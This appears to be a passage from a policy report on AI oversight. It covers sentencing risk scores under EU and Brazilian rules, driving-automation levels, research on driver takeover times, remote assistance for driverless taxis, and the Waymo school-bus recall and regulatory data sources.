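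The EU is more permissive than Brazil about risk scores and stricter about research tools. Its AI Act bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, but allows other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk systems. A European court could therefore receive a score like OxRec's, while a Brazilian judge probably could not use one to justify a sentence. The EU also classes AI that helps judges research and interpret the facts or the law as high-risk, whereas Brazil puts much drafting support in its lower risk class.

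The AI Act and Brazil's rules also differ on what affected people must be told. The AI Act's right to an explanation extends to tools that only assist a judge. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that they used generative AI to help write it, although the court's internal system must record this. That record helps an auditor, but not a defendant who doesn't know it exists. The illustrative table would require notice in a criminal case even at low reliance.

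### Whether to ban scores from sentencing

One argument for a ban is that a sentence should punish what a person did, while a score describes what similar people tend to do. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The scores are also only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools, which measured how often each tool ranked a random person who reoffended or missed court above a random person who did neither. The results ranged from 64% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

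Fairness between groups is another problem. If one group has a higher recorded reoffending rate than another, an imperfect score generally can't both indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in each group and make each kind of error equally often in both. Developers have to choose between these two kinds of fairness, and defendants can't see which they chose if the formula is secret.

The main argument against a ban is that judges will predict reoffending anyway. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reviews research showing that judges differ substantially even on similar bail cases. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without more detention, or detention by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The real trial in Dane County found no such gains. Still, an auditor can rerun a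 published formula on thousands of old cases, which isn't possible with a judge's intuition.

A ban would also remove uses that help defendants. Virginia introduced its tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, and a simulation by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac suggests that following it consistently would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

The case for a ban is strongest for secret scores and for any score that a judge could use to lengthen a sentence. It is weaker for a published score that can only support an alternative to prison. Even then, a judge who receives no recommendation for an alternative can infer that the score was high, and could then lengthen the sentence. A court that wants to use such a score should first run a randomised trial and check whether defendants without a recommendation get longer sentences.

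## Road transport: from driver assistance to driverless vehicles

An error in driving software can kill within seconds, so all the systems in this section rate as severe. A defendant has weeks to appeal, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, so the most important safeguard is whatever can stop the car in time, whether that is a driver, a remote employee or the car itself.

### Three levels of automation and their tiers

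SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 features only warn the driver or help for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does. At Level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. According to *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people using Level 0 to 2 features are still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 car never needs a person to take over, but drives itself only in certain areas or conditions. Level 5 has no such limits.

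An engineer explains in Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars* that the levels describe who is responsible for what, and that a Level 4 car can drive worse than a Level 2 car. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels apply to features, not whole vehicles. One car can offer Level 3 on a motorway and Level 2 in town, and a driver who confuses the two may stop watching the road when they still need to watch it.

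| | Supervised assistance (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) | Driverless taxi (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, constantly | The car, until it asks the driver to take over | The car |
| AI reliance | Medium if the driver really watches, otherwise high | High | High |
| Tier | 3, or 4 without evidence of attention | 4 | 4 |
| What stops a dangerous action | The driver | The driver, or an automatic stop | An automatic stop |
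| Main weakness | Attention drifts | Slow or confused takeovers | Nobody on board can correct a mistake |

UNECE (2024), the UN body that writes vehicle rules, states that Level 2 systems "support — but do not replace — a driver". But the system steers without waiting for the driver to agree. A manufacturer should therefore assume high reliance unless it can show that drivers pay attention, for instance with a camera that tracks their eyes. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires cars with these systems to monitor whether the driver is still engaged.

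### How long drivers take to regain control

At Level 3, the driver may be watching a film when the car signals them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, mostly in driving simulators. The mean time to take over was 2.72 seconds, but the means in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

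The slowest result came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long people take when they have no reason to hurry. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Other conditions also made a difference:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
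| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is a reason for caution about the other results, because a real driver may go months without a takeover request and then have to respond to one without practice.

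Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

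Average takeover times also don't show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a bell curve, about one in forty would need more than eight seconds. The real share is probably higher, because takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also caution that individuals can take much longer than the average.

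### Why a quick takeover can be a poor one

Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. A startled driver who jerks the wheel without checking the next lane counts as having taken over, so a short takeover time can result from panic.

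In one experiment, drivers who had five seconds before reaching the hazard responded in 2.10 seconds on average, while those who had seven seconds responded in 2.89. Liang and colleagues conclude from the wider research that drivers with little time take over quickly but poorly, partly because they overreact. Even with seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, drivers had a poor understanding of the traffic around them. Recommended times in the experiments Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds. More time isn't always better, since drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

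Manufacturers should record what happens after the driver touches the controls, including whether the driver checks the mirrors, stays in lane and avoids a collision.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets the rules for an early form of Level 3. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and it keeps driving until then. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, and longer than the eight seconds that was enough for most of the older readers. But it is in the middle of the recommended range, and a driver who was asleep might need longer.

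The regulation doesn't depend on every driver responding within ten seconds, because the car stops automatically if the driver doesn't. The car must also brake by itself if a collision is imminent, and it may begin the automatic stop earlier after a severe failure. According to the copy published by MarkLines, an automotive data service, the driver can override the system at any time, and built-in screens must switch off entertainment when the takeover request appears. A handheld phone stays on, however, and handheld devices slowed drivers' responses the most.

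The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. Since January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, it has allowed up to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 361 metres in the same time. At the higher speed, the car's sensors must detect hazards much further ahead to give the driver the same ten-second warning.

### What replaces the driver in a driverless taxi

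A driverless taxi has no driver to hand control back to, so its main protection is the ability to brake and stop safely on its own. Choosing where to stop can be hard. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but then tried to pull over, which is usually safer than staying in the lane. In doing so, it dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse.

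Remote staff can help when a driverless car's software can't determine how to proceed. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, described its remote staff as advisers. They answer the software's queries or suggest a route, but the software keeps control of the car and can reject the advice. Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Tesla told the senator that its staff may also drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort.

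Remote advisers are too slow to prevent most collisions. A car at 35 mph (56 km/h) travels 156 metres in the ten seconds an adviser might need to look at the video and answer. Advisers can help only when the car has stopped or can wait. They can also receive more requests than they can handle, since a situation that makes one car request help may affect hundreds at once. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked the street while they waited.

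Remote staff make mistakes too. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The software then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while it was still picking up children. Nobody was hurt.

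In that case the software would have done better without the human. A safer design would let remote staff keep a car stopped, but not release it while its sensors still detect an extended stop arm. A car would occasionally get stuck behind a parked bus with a broken arm, which seems acceptable.

Passengers can usually press a button to request that the car pull over. This helps someone who feels ill or sees that the car has taken a wrong turn, but the driving system still determines where and when the car stops. The button would not have helped in Austin because the car was empty.

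Police and firefighters also need a way to intervene, because a stationary driverless taxi can block a fire engine. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to staff an emergency telephone line and fit cars with two-way voice communication. Emergency services can also send an electronic message directing a whole fleet to leave or avoid an area.

### Why an individual appeal fits badly

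An appeal can restore a benefit or correct a credit file, but it can't undo a crash. An injured pedestrian also never dealt with the operator, received no notice that AI was in use and has no decision to appeal. Children are most at risk from a car that ignores a school bus's stop arm, and they are even less likely to file a complaint or appeal.

Challenges to driving software therefore go through institutions that act for many people at once. Crash investigators can obtain logs and video to work out the cause, although the NTSB can only recommend changes. A recall can correct a whole fleet. In the United States, manufacturers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order them to do so.

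Regulators can stop a service faster by suspending its permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 crash. It judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV has the power to suspend that Tier 4 requires, and it doesn't depend on the company's fares.

Liability is the only one of these routes that pays the injured person. In the United States, the pedestrian usually has to sue and may need the company's own logs to prove a fault. A 2018 British law made this easier by requiring the insurer of a car that was driving itself to compensate the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

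### From a school bus in Atlanta to a recall

The January incident in Austin was one of many, and most earlier ones had a different cause. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, some cars then slowed or stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

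NHTSA learned from a news report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus on 22 September, close to children who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October with only that incident on file, but it thought others were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the school district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't yet been updated, but the district had no way to tell.

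The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about eight hours on school days, around the times when buses run. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, then emailed the company to ask whether it had complied and planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo agreed to a recall but not to the pause, because it believed the software update was sufficient.

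The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the recall took them off the road, but the recall filing describes only a software update, which every car had received more than three weeks before the filing. The recall added a public record and a legal duty to fix the defect, and both became useful when the violations continued.

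On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents came after the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citation since March. Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mainly during the winter. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a test, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer.

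The complaint reached the right people quickly, and the company changed its software within two months of the first known incident. The check on that correction was weaker. The update removed one cause, but a car in Austin still passed a bus in January because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A Tier 4 audit would have covered the remote staff as well as the code, and would have taken place after the August release but before the cars met school buses in traffic.

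Nobody used a power to suspend either. The school district had the evidence but no such power, and NHTSA asked about a pause without ordering one. Waymo has since shown that it can restrict its service while it works on a repair. In a recall over flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits by 20 April 2026, while the final fix was still in development (NHTSA, 2026). In another recall, over closed construction zones, it restricted motorway driving, according to an NHTSA notice. A pause around school hours would have been a similar precaution to protect children.

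### What the public can see

The school bus violations don't appear in the main US source of data on driverless cars because no car hit anyone. The data come from crash reports required by a 2021 federal order, which NHTSA relaxed in June 2025. Companies must report serious crashes within five days if an automated system was running shortly before the impact. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

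| Source | What it reveals | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| US federal crash-reporting order | Individual crashes of driverless cars, and the more serious crashes with Level 2 systems | Miles driven, near misses, violations without a crash, and descriptions that companies keep confidential |
| California's reports | Collisions, plus the mileage and disengagements of cars on test permits | Disengagements in commercial driverless service |
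| California's police notices | Traffic violations, with or without a crash | Violations that no officer sees |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Findings of independent inspectors and a yearly government report, once in force | Any regular record so far |

Crash counts can mislead without mileage. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million. The second company reports fewer crashes but has a higher crash rate, 10 per million miles compared with 4. Companies with good sensors and data links also report more crashes because they learn of more minor ones.

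California's disengagement reports list each time a test driver or the software switched off automated driving. The number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety because a cautious company that tells its testers to intervene early will report more of them. The DMV's 2025 draft rules would add data on hard braking and cars that stall in traffic.

Before July 2026, a California officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice isn't a fine, so its effect depends on whether the DMV acts on a pattern of notices. If incidents involving school buses in other states had led to similar notices, a regulator could have seen the pattern without waiting for a journalist to report it.

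Britain's Act has stronger rules on honesty. It can be a crime for a company to hide or falsify safety information, and inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so it is still unclear how much detail the public will get.

UN members adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform (UN News, 2026). These reports should give regulators much more than crash counts. They will help a school district only if regulators publish the results, along with the kind of figures on challenges that Tiers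 3 and 4 require.

### What the tier table can learn from car engineers

Car engineers were combining ratings of this kind long before driverless taxis. Under the international standard ISO 26262, they imagine a malfunction in a particular situation and rate it on three scales. Severity runs from S1, light injuries, to S3, probably fatal ones. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 according to how often cars are in that situation. Controllability describes whether the driver or others involved could avoid the harm. In C1 at least 99% of people could, in C2 at least 90%, and in C3 fewer than 90%. (Each scale also has a zero, for cases that need no further rating.)

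The classes match the sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 gives the strictest class, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. If the steering suddenly pulls a car towards oncoming traffic, the crash could kill (S3), cars often drive beside oncoming traffic (E4), and most drivers couldn't correct the steering in time (C3), so the total is 10 and the class is D. If the same fault built up so slowly that 99% of drivers could correct it, the total would be 8 and the class B.

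The illustrative tier table treats these two faults alike because reliance on the steering system is the same in both. Reliance describes whether a person judges independently, while controllability describes whether that person could still prevent the harm. An attentive Level 2 driver may judge independently but be unable to prevent the harm. A useful addition would be a rule that raises the tier by one if fewer than 90% of ordinary users avert the harm in a timed test. Supervised assistance that is subject to sudden steering faults would then move from Tier 3 to Tier 4, however closely drivers watch the road.

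The standard's guidance accepts 20 successes by 20 test drivers as support for C2. As with planted errors, a perfect score on 20 tests is weak evidence, so engineers also have to use judgement. To show with 95% confidence that 99% of drivers would succeed, about 300 drivers would have to take the test without a single failure. The test is much less meaningful for a driverless car, because only a pedestrian or another motorist could get out of the way.

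Exposure is a less suitable addition. The standard rates how often one vehicle is in a situation and deliberately excludes how many vehicles have the same part. Suppose a taxi meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. The rating would be lower because this is a tiny share of the taxi's driving time. But a fleet of taxis that runs the same software and covers two million miles a week would meet stopped school buses 400 times in that week. The tier table already counts everyone a shared fault could affect, and should keep doing so.

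ISO 26262 is also limited to electronics that malfunction, which matters for AI because software can run as written and still produce a bad decision. This happened with the Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin, where no part had broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of failure.
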